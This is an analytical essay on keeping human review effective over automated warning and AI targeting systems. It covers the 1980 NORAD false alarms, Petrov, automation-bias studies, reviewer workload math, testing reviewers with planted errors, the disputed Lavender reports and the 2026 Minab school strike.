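The next false alarm began at about 2.26 in the morning on 3 June 1980, when SAC's display showed two submarine missiles heading for the United States, and eighteen seconds later it showed more. SAC telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of any launch, but SAC still ordered its bomber crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines. *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from Secretary of Defense Brown to President Carter, describes what followed. SAC's screen soon showed 2,020 missiles, supposedly detected by a radar network that had detected none. After twelve minutes the Pentagon's screen showed 200 missiles, and shortly afterwards it showed 220 intercontinental missiles that had supposedly already landed.

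Hart and Goldwater's interviews suggest that all the command posts had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors showed nothing, and the numbers differed between posts and didn't follow the sequence of a real attack. Ending the alert took much longer. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference largely to make sure everyone knew there was no threat, but the call set off a standard precaution, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD had confirmed that nothing was happening. The conference ended 32 minutes after the first false display, and SAC stood its crews down a minute later.

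The fault was in a device that prepared NORAD's messages for the other command posts. NORAD continuously tested the lines by sending messages in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. A failed 46-cent chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. NORAD's own screens received the data by another route, so its staff could not see the false numbers they were sending.

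Engineers quickly added software to catch the error, but it failed to stop a second false alarm on 6 June. SAC's crews started their engines again. This time NORAD immediately gave a rating of "no confidence", and the alert ended after 17 minutes.

The later fixes dealt with the route the data took. NORAD got a screen showing its outgoing messages, and no warning could go out unless its commander released it. Line tests no longer looked like attack warnings. SAC's duty officer previously had instructions to alert the crews at any sign of attack. Now, under most conditions, the officer first had to compare NORAD's data with the direct feed from the sensors.

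Hart and Goldwater concluded that the country had not been at all close to nuclear war. GAO (1985) later told Congress that US forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The senators' conclusion about war is better supported, since the sensors detected no attack at any point and any US launch would have needed several further decisions. But the political scientist Scott Sagan, whose work the National Security Archive summarises, points out that a Soviet missile test at the same moment could have made the false warning far more convincing. This was a realistic possibility, because on 15 March 1980 a Soviet exercise with four submarine missiles had triggered a threat assessment conference when one of them seemed to be heading towards the United States. If the chip had failed that day, officers would have seen real launches on their sensors and a false attack on their screens.

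### September 1983: Stanislav Petrov

The Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov had much less evidence to work with. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, he was on duty at a bunker near Moscow where officers checked warnings from the new Oko satellites. The computer reported one American missile launch and then four more, all with its highest reliability rating.

Petrov found that readings from other Oko satellites matched the warning, according to a case study by Chatham House, a London research institute. This was weak confirmation, because the satellites used the same kind of sensor and the same software. Bad weather ruled out a visual check. The ground radars showed nothing, but in the first minutes that was also weak evidence, because they could detect a missile only once it had risen above the horizon, perhaps fifteen minutes before it landed.

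Petrov relied mainly on judgement. He thought an American first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and the reliability rating seemed suspiciously high for the conditions. He had also spent weeks debugging the computer and knew how poorly it worked. He reported a false alarm to headquarters, though he later put the odds of a real attack at 50/50. At those odds, his report was right if acting on a false warning was worse than being slow to act on a true one.

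In *False alarm, nuclear danger*, Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) think the likely cause of the false alarm was sunlight reflecting off high clouds above a missile base in Montana. The satellite, the base and the sun had lined up in a way the satellite's designers had not foreseen. The next year, the Soviet Union apparently began using a satellite in a different orbit as a backup, to view the American missile fields from a second angle. Petrov thought the investigators tried to blame him.

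The popular story that Petrov saved the world exaggerates his role. Korducki (2025), in *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*, quotes Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, who says that alerts went up the chain of command automatically and that Petrov could neither order nor stop a launch. *Did Stanislav Petrov save the world in 1983?* (2022) adds that the Soviet Union had built its forces to absorb an attack and then retaliate, so its leaders had less reason to launch on a warning alone. Still, a different report from Petrov could have alarmed those leaders when tensions were very high. The American officers of 1980 had better evidence than Petrov, so they needed to rely less on judgement.

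### Commitments to human control of nuclear weapons

Several nuclear powers have since promised to keep people in control. In 2022 the United States said it would keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons, and Britain and France made a similar commitment. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The US defence act for fiscal year 2025 states that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's nuclear decisions. These are mostly political promises, and no inspectors check whether they are kept.

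The word "informing" matters because all the false alarms above began in the warning system, before any leader had a decision to make. A promise that covers only the decision to launch, like the one between Biden and Xi, would still allow a president to base that decision on an automated warning that nobody had checked against the sensors.

A US national security memorandum of October 2024 and its companion framework went further and barred agencies from using AI to remove the human from these steps. The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI*, by a former chief AI officer of the US agency that analyses satellite imagery, called the memorandum a modern guardrail. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, President Trump rescinded the 2024 memorandum on 5 June 2026 with a new one that also revoked some other Biden-era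 restrictions.

The framework took its authority from the 2024 memorandum, so its nuclear ban has probably lapsed as an instruction to agencies unless another order preserves it. The Washington Examiner's *Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn't know that yet* (2026) reports that the new memorandum calls for controllable and accountable AI and gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive on autonomous weapons so that AI respects the chain of command. These requirements are much looser than a ban on removing people from nuclear decisions. The policy in the 2025 defence act doesn't depend on either memorandum.

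### Whether explanations and confidence scores help

Independent evidence helps only if people use it. In *Electronic Checklists*, Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992) tested how pilots in a flight simulator handled an engine fire. An automated checklist wrongly advised them to shut down the engine that was not on fire, and 75 per cent did so, although other cockpit instruments contradicted the advice. With a traditional checklist, 25 per cent made the same mistake, so a quarter of the pilots would probably have made it without the automation.

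*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026), which cites these figures, distinguishes people who never look at the contrary evidence from people who see it and follow the machine anyway. A rule that pilots must read out the engine temperatures before shutting down an engine would help the first group but might do little for the second. The paper also cites a 2023 study in which wrong advice from software made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate at reading mammograms, even though they had the images in front of them.

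Explaining an AI's answer may not prompt people to reconsider it, though designers often hope it will. In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues tested explanations with reviews and law school admission questions, on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, and did not improve their joint accuracy more than a confidence score alone did. Vaccaro and colleagues' review of 106 experiments likewise found that neither explanations nor confidence scores significantly improved how well people and AI performed together.

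Confidence scores seem to help people decide when to rely on a machine. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked people to predict strangers' incomes with AI advice. Participants followed the advice more when the score was high, but their decisions became no more accurate. The researchers suggested that better decisions may also require people to know something that makes up for the AI's errors. That is a problem for a reviewer who sees only the software's screen. A system can also report high confidence when it is wrong, as Petrov's computer did.

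In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems* (2023), Vasconcelos and colleagues had people solve mazes with an AI's help. Explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers when the maze was hard and the explanation made the answer easy to check, for example by highlighting a path that the person could follow by eye. Similarly, a nomination that reads only "Vehicle pattern matches known storage sites" could include a link to a dated photograph of the loading bay, so that an analyst has something to check.

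Jovchevski and colleagues would go further and have the system show "defeaters", which are considerations that count against its recommendation. This seems worth trying in target review, but a defeater drawn from the same database as the recommendation can't reveal that the database is wrong.

### Machine-drafted intelligence and Directive 203

The same problem is harder to spot in written analysis, where a fluent paragraph can hide how few sources support it. *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis* (Chivvis and Kavanagh, 2024) describes a workshop in which experts worked through an imagined Chinese blockade of Taiwan. When the organisers offered them a hypothetical AI adviser, the participants immediately wanted to know why it made its recommendations and how these compared with the views of the human experts in the room. But one participant likened it to having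 Henry Kissinger at the table, and an analyst might well hesitate to contradict such an adviser.

US intelligence agencies already have rules for showing the basis of a judgement. The 2015 version of Intelligence Community Directive 203 sets nine standards for analysis, three of which are directly relevant to checking a machine's draft.

The standard on sourcing requires analysts to describe the quality and credibility of their sources, including how old the information is and whether someone may be trying to deceive them. Software can speed up checking by attaching a reference to every sentence, but a reference shows only where a claim came from. Suppose a draft cites five reports that a missile brigade has moved, and four of them summarise the same intercepted phone call. The draft has two sources, and the reviewer can discover this only by tracing each report to its origin. US analysts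 made a similar mistake before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Their claim that Iraq had mobile biological weapons plants rested almost entirely on one defector, code-named Curveball, whose many reports turned out to be false.

The directive defines "likely" as a probability of 55 to 80 per cent and "very likely" as 80 to 95 per cent. It also requires analysts to keep the probability of an event separate from their confidence in the evidence. A language model can use these terms, but its "likely" may not correspond to any tested probability. An agency can test this by collecting a few hundred of the model's "likely" judgements and counting how many came true. If only 40 per cent did, reviewers should stop reading the model's "likely" as 55 to 80 per cent. Until an agency has run this test for a particular model and subject, the analyst who signs the draft has to supply the probability.

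Under the standard on alternatives, analysts should consider other explanations when the uncertainty is significant. Software is good at producing these and may well list more than a tired analyst would. But if it found only reports that the brigade had moved, its alternatives will only explain why the brigade moved. To test the possibility that the brigade is still at its base, someone has to search separately for evidence of that, preferably before reading the draft.

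## Sizing human review and testing whether it works

Reviewers need time to search separately for contrary evidence. Twenty reviewers on twelve-hour shifts have 14,400 minutes between them. If the software nominates 1,000 targets that day, they have 14.4 minutes for each one, and if it nominates 5,000, they have 2.9. Requiring two people to read every nomination halves the time each reader has, to 7.2 and 1.4 minutes.

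These figures are upper limits, because nobody reviews targets for twelve hours without a break. If meals, briefings and handovers take up a quarter of the shift, 14.4 minutes becomes 10.8. In the invented warehouse case, the analyst needed fifty minutes to get a new image and find out who held the lease. Twenty reviewers who did nothing else could make 288 checks of that length in a day, so even at 1,000 nominations they would have to choose which ones to examine properly.

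### How delay grows as reviewers near full load

Nominations also don't arrive at even intervals. When several come at once, some have to wait, and a busy reviewer has few idle minutes in which to catch up. In the simplest model of a queue, the average time from a nomination's arrival to the end of its review is

s / (1−ρ),

where s is the average length of a review and ρ is the reviewer's load, meaning the share of working time that reviews take up. If a review takes 10 minutes, a nomination takes 20 minutes in all at 50 per cent load and 100 minutes at 90 per cent. The model assumes a single reviewer, arrivals at random and reviews that vary a good deal in length.

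Sharing one queue among many reviewers shortens the wait considerably, because a new nomination goes to whoever is free first.

| Load | One reviewer with a separate queue | Twenty reviewers sharing a queue |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 90% | 100 minutes | 13 minutes |
| 99% | 1,000 minutes | 57 minutes |

A large cell can therefore run at 90 per cent load with little delay, provided that any reviewer can handle any nomination. If every nomination also needs approval from the only lawyer on duty, the lawyer's queue behaves like the middle column. Above 100 per cent load, the backlog grows however the work is divided. Twenty reviewers who take ten minutes per nomination can finish 120 an hour, so if 132 arrive each hour, the backlog grows by 12 an hour until someone starts reviewing less thoroughly.

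Under the same model, urgent targets may need fewer reviewers than expected. American forces struck about 105 dynamic targets a day in Iran. If these arrived at random around the clock and each took ten minutes to review, one reviewer on duty would be busy 73 per cent of the time, and the average target would take 37 minutes, including the wait. A second reviewer would cut that to about 12. Real targets would come in clusters, so delays would be longer, but this part of the work would still need only a handful of extra staff.

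### Smaller targeting cells

Armed forces have been moving towards smaller targeting teams. Kahn and colleagues, citing a 2024 report by Emelia Probasco, compare a targeting cell of about 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which used Maven before 2026, with one of more than 2,000. They add that the corps cut the time needed to target accurately by a factor of 100.

This comparison doesn't establish that 20 people catch as many mistakes as 2,000. The 2003 figure counts support staff, so the two cells may have divided up the work differently. More importantly, the comparison covers how fast and how well a cell produces targets, and a cell can match another's output while catching fewer mistakes. If just one in a hundred of the 2,000 questioned a target in the course of other work, that would be 20 people, as many as the entire new cell.

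Cuts elsewhere can weaken review even if the number of reviewers stays the same. In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan to reduce civilian harm, which put specialists in its regional commands and led to a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. American newspapers reported in March 2025 that the Trump administration was moving to close the centre and the policy office that worked alongside it. Such specialists help planners find out whether civilians use the buildings near a target. Without them, a reviewer may spend the same time on each target but learn less.

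### The disputed accounts of Lavender

The most widely quoted figure for the length of a review, 20 seconds, comes from Israel's war in Gaza. Abraham (2024), in *‘Lavender’*, drew on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers to describe a system that marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One source said they normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the person was male. The officers said the army knew the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases, yet in the early weeks of the war it let them adopt the lists without examining the raw intelligence.

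Reviewing 37,000 names at 20 seconds each would take 206 hours, which twenty people on twelve-hour shifts could finish in a day. At 20 minutes each, the same twenty people would need 51 days. If 10 per cent of the names were wrong, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake. Checking that the target is male would catch a mistake only when the system had marked a woman, not when it had marked a man with the wrong name or with only a loose connection to a militant group.

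Israel's army, the IDF (2024), rejects this account in a statement last updated in October 2026. It describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and says that being listed in it can't be the sole basis for attacking someone. It says a trained analyst must identify each target, an authorised intelligence officer must approve it, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. For Habsora, a related system that suggests buildings and other objects as possible targets, the analyst must also independently examine the basis of each suggestion. In its reply to the Guardian, the IDF denied using AI to identify terrorist operatives or to predict whether a person is one.

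Both accounts could be partly true, because the army mostly describes what its rules require and the officers describe what they did. But they conflict over whether the army relaxed the rules early in the war. The army's statement doesn't give review times, the number of analysts or the share of suggestions rejected, any of which would be more informative than another description of the procedure. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the army does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets in large numbers.

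In a footnote to later work, Kahn and colleagues call the reports of reviews lasting only seconds "likely incorrect", citing a 2024 article by Elizabeth Dwoskin. They say the use of Lavender instead reflected the levels of confidence commanders were willing to accept. This explanation doesn't rule out hasty checks. A commander who accepts a lower level of confidence gets more names, and a larger share of them are wrong, so reviewers have more mistakes to find and less time to find each one.

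A Washington Post investigation, carried by the NZ Herald, reported that the army used Habsora to generate hundreds of additional targets quickly and so keep up the pace of the war. In September 2026 the documentary *NAZA*, produced by the Guardian, added testimony from 24 anonymous military and intelligence personnel (Tech Times UK, *New Venice Documentary 'NAZA' Exposes Israel's Targeting Systems in Gaza*, 2026). The army said nobody could independently verify one interviewee's service and role (Ynet, *IDF rejects NAZA claim it approved Gaza strike risking 500 civilian deaths*, 2026), and later denied again that it had let AI select targets (Ben Kimon, *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film*, 2026). Yuval Abraham, who wrote the 2024 article, also made the film with Rachel Szor, so the film is not a fully independent check on the article.

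The figure of 20 seconds is therefore best read as one person's account of their own practice, which others may or may not have shared. The number of strikes doesn't show how long reviews took either. The army said it attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days, or about 429 a day. Twenty reviewers could have spent 34 minutes on each target. Whether they did depends on how many reviewers the army had and how many nominated targets they had to review beyond those the air force struck.

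### Four ways to give reviewers more time

Suppose the cell of twenty reviewers faces 5,000 nominations a day. Its commander could ask for more staff, sort the cases by risk or limit the number of nominations. A legislature could set a minimum time for each decision.

| Remedy | Effect on review | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| More staff | 100 reviewers restore 14.4 minutes each | Five times as many trained people |
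| Sorting by risk | 20 minutes each for the riskiest 500, about 1 minute for the rest | Mistakes in the low-risk group get almost no review |
| Five-second legal minimum | Stops instant approval | Five seconds per decision, with no time for outside checks |
| Cap on nominations | 720 nominations get 20 minutes each | The other 4,280 wait or drop out |

Hiring more reviewers adds the least delay and also shortens the queue. But the new reviewers have to be good enough to meet the override condition. An armed force that fills eighty posts in a hurry may raise its wrongful override rate more than its catch rate, and in a war it may not have eighty suitable people to spare.

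Sorting by risk takes little effort and is probably the best use of a fixed staff, but much depends on who does the sorting. If the software sends its most confident nominations to the fast lane, a building with an old database entry and a high score gets one minute of review. Sorting works better on facts that don't depend on the score, such as the age of the newest image, the distance to a school and whether a strike could start a wider war. The cell should also fully review a random sample from the fast lane, because otherwise nobody would learn that the sorting had failed.

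In Talbert (2026), in *The Triage Trap*, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist makes a similar case for slowing only some decisions. Talbert would let machines run at full speed in missile defence and would protect human judgement in deliberate strikes with irreversible consequences. Three of the proposed safeguards are specific enough to cost:

- Different people find the target and authorise the strike. This strains a small unit's manpower and adds delay.
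- The screen hides the software's confidence score until the analyst has recorded a first judgement. This adds almost no time.
- The person who authorises the strike states in one sentence why the target meets the criteria now. If this takes 30 seconds, 1,000 nominations use up about eight hours, or 3.5 per cent of the cell's time.

Talbert concedes that people under pressure will find ways around such rules and that the one-sentence reason can become a formality. An analyst can comply with the rule by pasting "meets criteria, pattern confirmed" into 300 files.

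A minimum review time set by law is harder for a unit to drop when it gets busy. ARI, an American AI policy group, wants Congress to require that a human have at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous lethal engagement. Commanders could waive the rule when a mission required it, but would have to notify Congress, and defensive systems that must act without delay would be exempt. ARI argues that people need at least about three seconds to form even a minimal picture of a situation, and that their understanding improves until about seven seconds and only slowly after that. Part of the evidence for this comes from a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars.

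Five seconds might let an operator notice that a radar track looks wrong, and ARI presents it as a bare minimum that also needs training and good screen design. It would do very little for target lists, which the proposal doesn't clearly cover. Unlike a driver, who can see the road, an analyst can't see from the screen that a food distributor has taken over a warehouse. The 20-second checks that Abraham describes would also satisfy a five-second rule. A reviewer could meet a longer minimum by leaving the file open without reading it.

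A cap on nominations is the only remedy that guarantees time for review without new staff, because it fixes the workload. It is also the easiest for superiors to overrule. In the fiercely critical essay *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, Ben Daniel (2026) retells an account from the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth of a meeting about 48 hours into the war. The army's chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, told ministers that the air force had struck 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it had not struck 5,000. Halevi replied that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets, and Netanyahu said, "I don’t care about targets." If the account is accurate, the time needed to approve targets was acting as a cap, and Netanyahu wanted it removed.

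### The military case against delay

Delay can also lead to deaths. A launcher that gets away during a review may fire on a town an hour later, and soldiers under attack can't wait for a second reader. ARI wants a legal minimum but accepts that the side that observes and decides faster has a real advantage. Talbert warns that against an equal opponent, "slow can be dead." Delay can also make a strike less safe for civilians, because a street that was empty in an image taken at noon may not be empty at two o'clock.

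These arguments are strong for missile defence and moving targets, but weak for fixed targets such as bridges and arms factories. Of the 13,000 targets that General Caine counted in Iran, 9,000 were not dynamic. For most of those, an extra twenty minutes of review would probably have done little harm beyond taking up the reviewers' time, as long as it took place before the planners closed the day's list.

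### Why an override rate proves little

Once an organisation has bought its reviewers more time, it needs to know whether they use it well. Managers often look first at the override rate, the share of all assessments that reviewers reject, because the software can count it automatically. In terms of the error rate e, the catch rate h and the wrongful override rate f, it is

e·h + (1−e)·f.

Two cells can have the same override rate even if one catches a much larger share of the software's errors. Suppose each overrides 1 per cent of nominations. In the first, the software is wrong 1 per cent of the time, and reviewers catch 90 per cent of its errors and wrongly reject 0.1 per cent of correct nominations. In the second, the software is wrong 10 per cent of the time, and reviewers catch 10 per cent of its errors and never reject a correct nomination.

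| Per 1,000 nominations | Accurate software, alert reviewers | Poor software, passive reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong nominations | 10 | 100 |
| Wrong nominations overridden | 9 | 10 |
| Correct nominations overridden | 1 | 0 |
| Total overrides | 10 | 10 |
| Wrong nominations that get through | 1 | 90 |

Checking whether the overrides were justified is even more misleading. All ten of the passive reviewers' overrides were right, while the alert reviewers made one mistake. An inspector who read only the rejected files would therefore favor the passive reviewers, even though they let 90 errors through.

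A falling override rate is equally ambiguous. If overrides drop from 3 per cent to 1 per cent after an update, the new software may be better or the reviewers may have started to trust it too much. If a manager responds by demanding more overrides, reviewers will make more, and many will be wrong. The rate is still worth watching because a sudden change is a reason to investigate. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework by 20 researchers from several disciplines, judges oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, which a count of overrides cannot measure.

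Auditing a random sample of approved nominations is a better test of whether review works. In the passive cell, about 9 per cent of approvals are wrong, so auditors who checked 50 thoroughly could expect to find four or five mistakes. In the alert cell, they would probably find none. At fifty minutes each, the 50 audits would take about 42 hours. But auditors need to find out the truth about each target, and for many targets they can't.

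### How many planted errors a test needs

With planted errors, nobody has to discover the truth, because the person who made the error already knows it. If a supervisor gives 20 to each cell, the alert reviewers should catch about 18 and the passive ones about 2. The supervisor can then work backwards to the error rate of the software. If r is the override rate, then

e = (r−f) / (h−f).

If reviewers override 1 per cent of the software's assessments, catch 10 per cent of planted errors and never override a correct assessment, the software must be wrong about 10 per cent of the time. This estimate holds only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as real ones.

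Small tests give only rough estimates. If a cell catches three of twenty, its true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 38 per cent. That result is enough to show that something is wrong, but not whether last month's training helped.

Showing that reviewers have a very low miss rate takes more tests. Reviewers who miss 5 per cent of errors have about a 4.6 per cent chance of catching 60 in a row (0.95 to the power of 60). A cell that catches all 60 therefore has a miss rate below about 5 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. As a rule of thumb, n tests without a miss put the upper limit on the miss rate at about 3/n, so showing a rate below 1 per cent takes about 300 tests. One miss in 60 raises the upper limit from about 5 per cent to nearly 8.

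If twenty reviewers share 1,000 nominations a day, one planted error per person per day takes about 2 per cent of their time. The cell completes 60 tests in three days, but each reviewer needs 60 working days to complete 60. Individual results matter because the cell's average can hide one person who approves everything. The 60 errors also have to vary. Catching 60 out-of-date images would show that reviewers check dates, but not that they would notice five reports repeating the same intercepted phone call.

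The test should also include nominations known to be correct. Reviewers who expect planted errors may start rejecting anything unusual, which raises both the catch rate and the wrongful override rate. Without correct cases, the supervisor would see only the higher catch rate and wrongly conclude that the reviewers were good at spotting errors.

Planting false targets in a live system is also dangerous. In November 1979, test data on NORAD's live screens set off a nuclear alert. A planted target should carry a hidden tag that keeps it out of any order, and the system should withdraw it as soon as the reviewer decides. Someone outside the cell should keep a separate list of planted targets and confirm at the end of the shift that all of them are gone. If a unit can't guarantee this, it should run the test on a copy of the system, even though reviewers will then know they are being tested and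 will probably try harder.

### False threat images in airport screening

Airports have used planted errors in routine work for many years. Under a method called threat image projection, software adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener reports a threat, a message appears saying that the image was a test, and the bag can continue. If the screener clears the bag, a message appears saying that they missed the threat. The software records hits and misses for each screener and each kind of weapon, so managers can see, for example, that a screener finds guns easily but overlooks explosives.

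The false images also deal with people's tendency to miss real threats because they are so rare, a problem that target reviewers share. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for objects in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the objects when half the pictures contained one, but 30 per cent when only 1 per cent of the pictures did. People reviewing software that is wrong one time in a hundred work under similar conditions.

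Professional training doesn't remove the effect. In *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, Wolfe, Brunstein and colleagues (2013) tested 125 new American screeners on simulated bags. These screeners too found a larger share of the threats when half the bags contained one than when 5 per cent or fewer did. After a block of bags with frequent threats and immediate feedback, they did better on the next block, in which threats were rare again. This was partly because they had become more willing to report a threat, which can also mean more false alarms.

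For a targeting cell, this suggests that planting one error in every fifty nominations may be enough to measure reviewers' performance but not to improve it, because it would raise the share of wrong nominations from 1 per cent to only about 3 per cent. A short practice session at the start of each shift, with many errors and instant feedback, seems more likely to keep reviewers alert, but this result comes from X-ray images and would need to be tested on intelligence files.

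Airports also show that good scores on planted images can be trusted only to a limited extent. In 2015, after American screeners had worked with false images for years, ABC News reported that undercover investigators had got mock explosives or banned weapons through checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. Those tests covered body searches as well as X-rays, so they don't measure the X-ray screeners alone. But the investigators chose hiding places as an attacker would, while a library of false images contains only the threats its designers thought of. An armed force could copy the undercover tests by asking a separate team to build decoys and false records, feed them in through the ordinary sensors and databases, and see whether anyone in the cell objects.

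## How an objection reaches the official who decides

An analyst who spots a mistake still has to tell someone who can act on it in time. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, American forces appear to have struck a primary school in Minab that one of their analysts had reportedly recognised as a school in 2019. The analyst had recorded this in a software tool that was not linked to the database planners used to develop targets.

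### The route an objection takes

In the hypothetical warehouse case, the analyst could record a doubt in several places. A remark in a chat window is lost within days. A note attached to the satellite image lasts longer, but only people who open that image will see it. A note on the warehouse's entry in the authoritative record is shown to anyone who considers the warehouse as a target.

Notes don't transfer between these places automatically. American target databases identify each installation by a Basic Encyclopedia number, while an imagery tool might file notes by coordinates or image date. Unless a person or a program matches the note to that number, a planner who looks up the installation will find no sign of the doubt.

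Even a note in the right place can go unread for years. In RSN's *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*, a former senior defence official says that once analysts have entered a building as a possible target, it may not get another review until commanders consider a strike. The system therefore has to alert a named person, such as whoever maintains the entry, when a note arrives, and alert someone else if that person doesn't reply.

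Who can enter an objection also matters. The colleague who found out about the warehouse's new lease might work in another office and have no access to the target database. Letting more people object brings in more knowledge but also more mistaken objections, which somebody has to answer.

Finally, there has to be a rule for what happens if the chief doesn't answer an objection. Letting the strike go ahead means that a chief who is asleep has in effect approved it, but holding it lets an unfounded objection delay a justified strike. If a wrong strike is 20 times as bad as a lost target, a 5 per cent chance of error justifies an override. A specific report that a building has become a school puts the chance of error well above that, even if the analyst who made it is often wrong.

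### The strike on Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood beside a naval base of the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's parallel military force, in a building that had once belonged to the base. Satellite images show a single compound in 2013, but by 2016 a fence separated the school from the base and the school had its own entrance, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

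Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) gives the fullest account of the morning of the strike. At about 9.40, news came that bombs were falling on Tehran, and teachers phoned parents to collect their children. One father collected his son and left two young relatives waiting for their own father. Ten minutes later, he heard the explosions. Munitions hit at least five buildings in the compound, and the school collapsed. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis, says a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the school while 170 to 264 pupils were there.

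Sources differ on how many people died. Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian casualties, identified 157 people by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger, and puts the total at no more than 168. Just Security gives at least 165. Human Rights Watch (2026) reports that Iranian authorities told the New York Times at least 175 people died. The Siasat Daily's *Report reveals horrors of US missile strike on school in Iran’s Minab* cites Sky News for a figure of at least 156.

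Iranian state media gave the highest count, 182 people, including 168 children and 14 teachers. But the Associated Press describes 168 as the state media's total for everyone killed, so the count of 182 may come from mistaking that total for the number of children. Airwars has the most reliable figure because it is based on names, although the group had to work from outside Iran.

### What officials have said and what unnamed sources have said

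The US government has said very little on the record about the cause. President Trump said in June, "I don't think it was us." In July he conceded that old intelligence or an American mistake might be responsible, but doubted that any report could be conclusive. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth has said only that the Pentagon will release its findings when the time is right.

Almost everything else comes from people who would not give their names. In March, sources told several news organisations about the military's preliminary findings. *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* (Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore) cites two people briefed on the findings, who said that US forces hit the school by accident while attacking the base. Central Command had drawn up the coordinates from outdated data. Human Rights Watch, summarising another news report, traces that data to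 the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service. The Washington Post (2026) confirmed with a US official and a person familiar with the targeting that the initial inquiry pointed to American forces. Because this many separate reports agree, it is close to certain that American forces were responsible and that the data was outdated.

The evidence for the 2019 note is weaker but still good. A US official told the Associated Press that one analyst had identified the school as much as seven years earlier, and that the people who develop targets did not know. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, the Los Angeles Times reported that the analyst had used a digital tool that was not linked to the official target database.

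A third claim is that, in the last weeks before the war, senior commanders bypassed warnings that intelligence on Iranian targets was badly out of date. Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* attributes this to three CNN sources, two of whom said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets. This is the most damaging claim but the least well supported, because it rests on one news organisation's sources and the commanders have not given their side.

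Senators have written two letters about these events. In one, 25 members of the U.S. Senate (2026) list the unlinked note, the repeated reviews and the ignored warnings, but they attribute them to press reports and ask whether they are true. That letter is therefore neither official confirmation nor evidence independent of those reports.

A blogger guesses in *27 Years Later, Still Bombing the Wrong Targets* (dolos) that the database listed the whole compound under one reference number. If so, the school had no entry of its own to correct, and someone would have had to split the old entry in two. That would help explain why nobody did, but no official has confirmed that the compound was listed this way.

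The age of the pictures also explains less than it seems to. According to The Decoder, The New York Times reported that planners used seven-year-old imagery. A picture from 2019 should already have shown the fence, which was there by 2016. Someone had to compare that picture with an earlier one, or read the analyst's note, to notice the change.

### How the target database missed the change

The official target database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in updates. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. The Decoder, drawing on the Los Angeles Times, reports that at least two other intelligence databases were never connected to the official one, and that target data in Syria in the mid-2010s was sometimes ten or twenty years old. When a reporter asked about the flaws, the DIA, which runs both systems, did not address them directly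 and pointed to its analysts' thorough work.

Analysts reviewed the Minab site several more times after 2019, and the entry stayed the same. The building was still standing, so if analysts started from the entry each time and checked only that the building was there, they were unlikely to find the mistake. To find it, a reviewer had to check what the building was for in a source other than the entry.

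There were later chances too. US doctrine includes an optional step called target vetting, which checks the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it for the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it asked for vetting.

The obvious fix would be to link the databases. A program could compare every note with every target's coordinates and flag the target's entry when they match. Some targeting experts would also have software check targets against public services such as Google Maps. An enemy could exploit this by labelling a missile store as a nursery, so a flag should send the target to a person for review rather than remove it automatically. Linking the databases also creates work, because if 2,000 notes match targets, someone has to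 read them all even if only 20 matter.

An objection can fail to reach the official who decides even when it passes only between people. In May 1999 American forces mistook the Chinese embassy in Belgrade for a Yugoslav arms agency and bombed it from the air. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, told Congress that an intelligence officer had doubted the location and telephoned colleagues working on the targets. The doubt never reached anyone who stopped the strike, and the databases that should have protected the embassy did not have its current address.

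### Whether AI played a part

Planners used AI widely in the campaign, and it may well have handled the school's entry. RSN's former defence official says analysts build target databases on the Maven Smart System. The Decoder repeats the doubtful claim that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Neither claim shows that software chose the school or judged it a military building.

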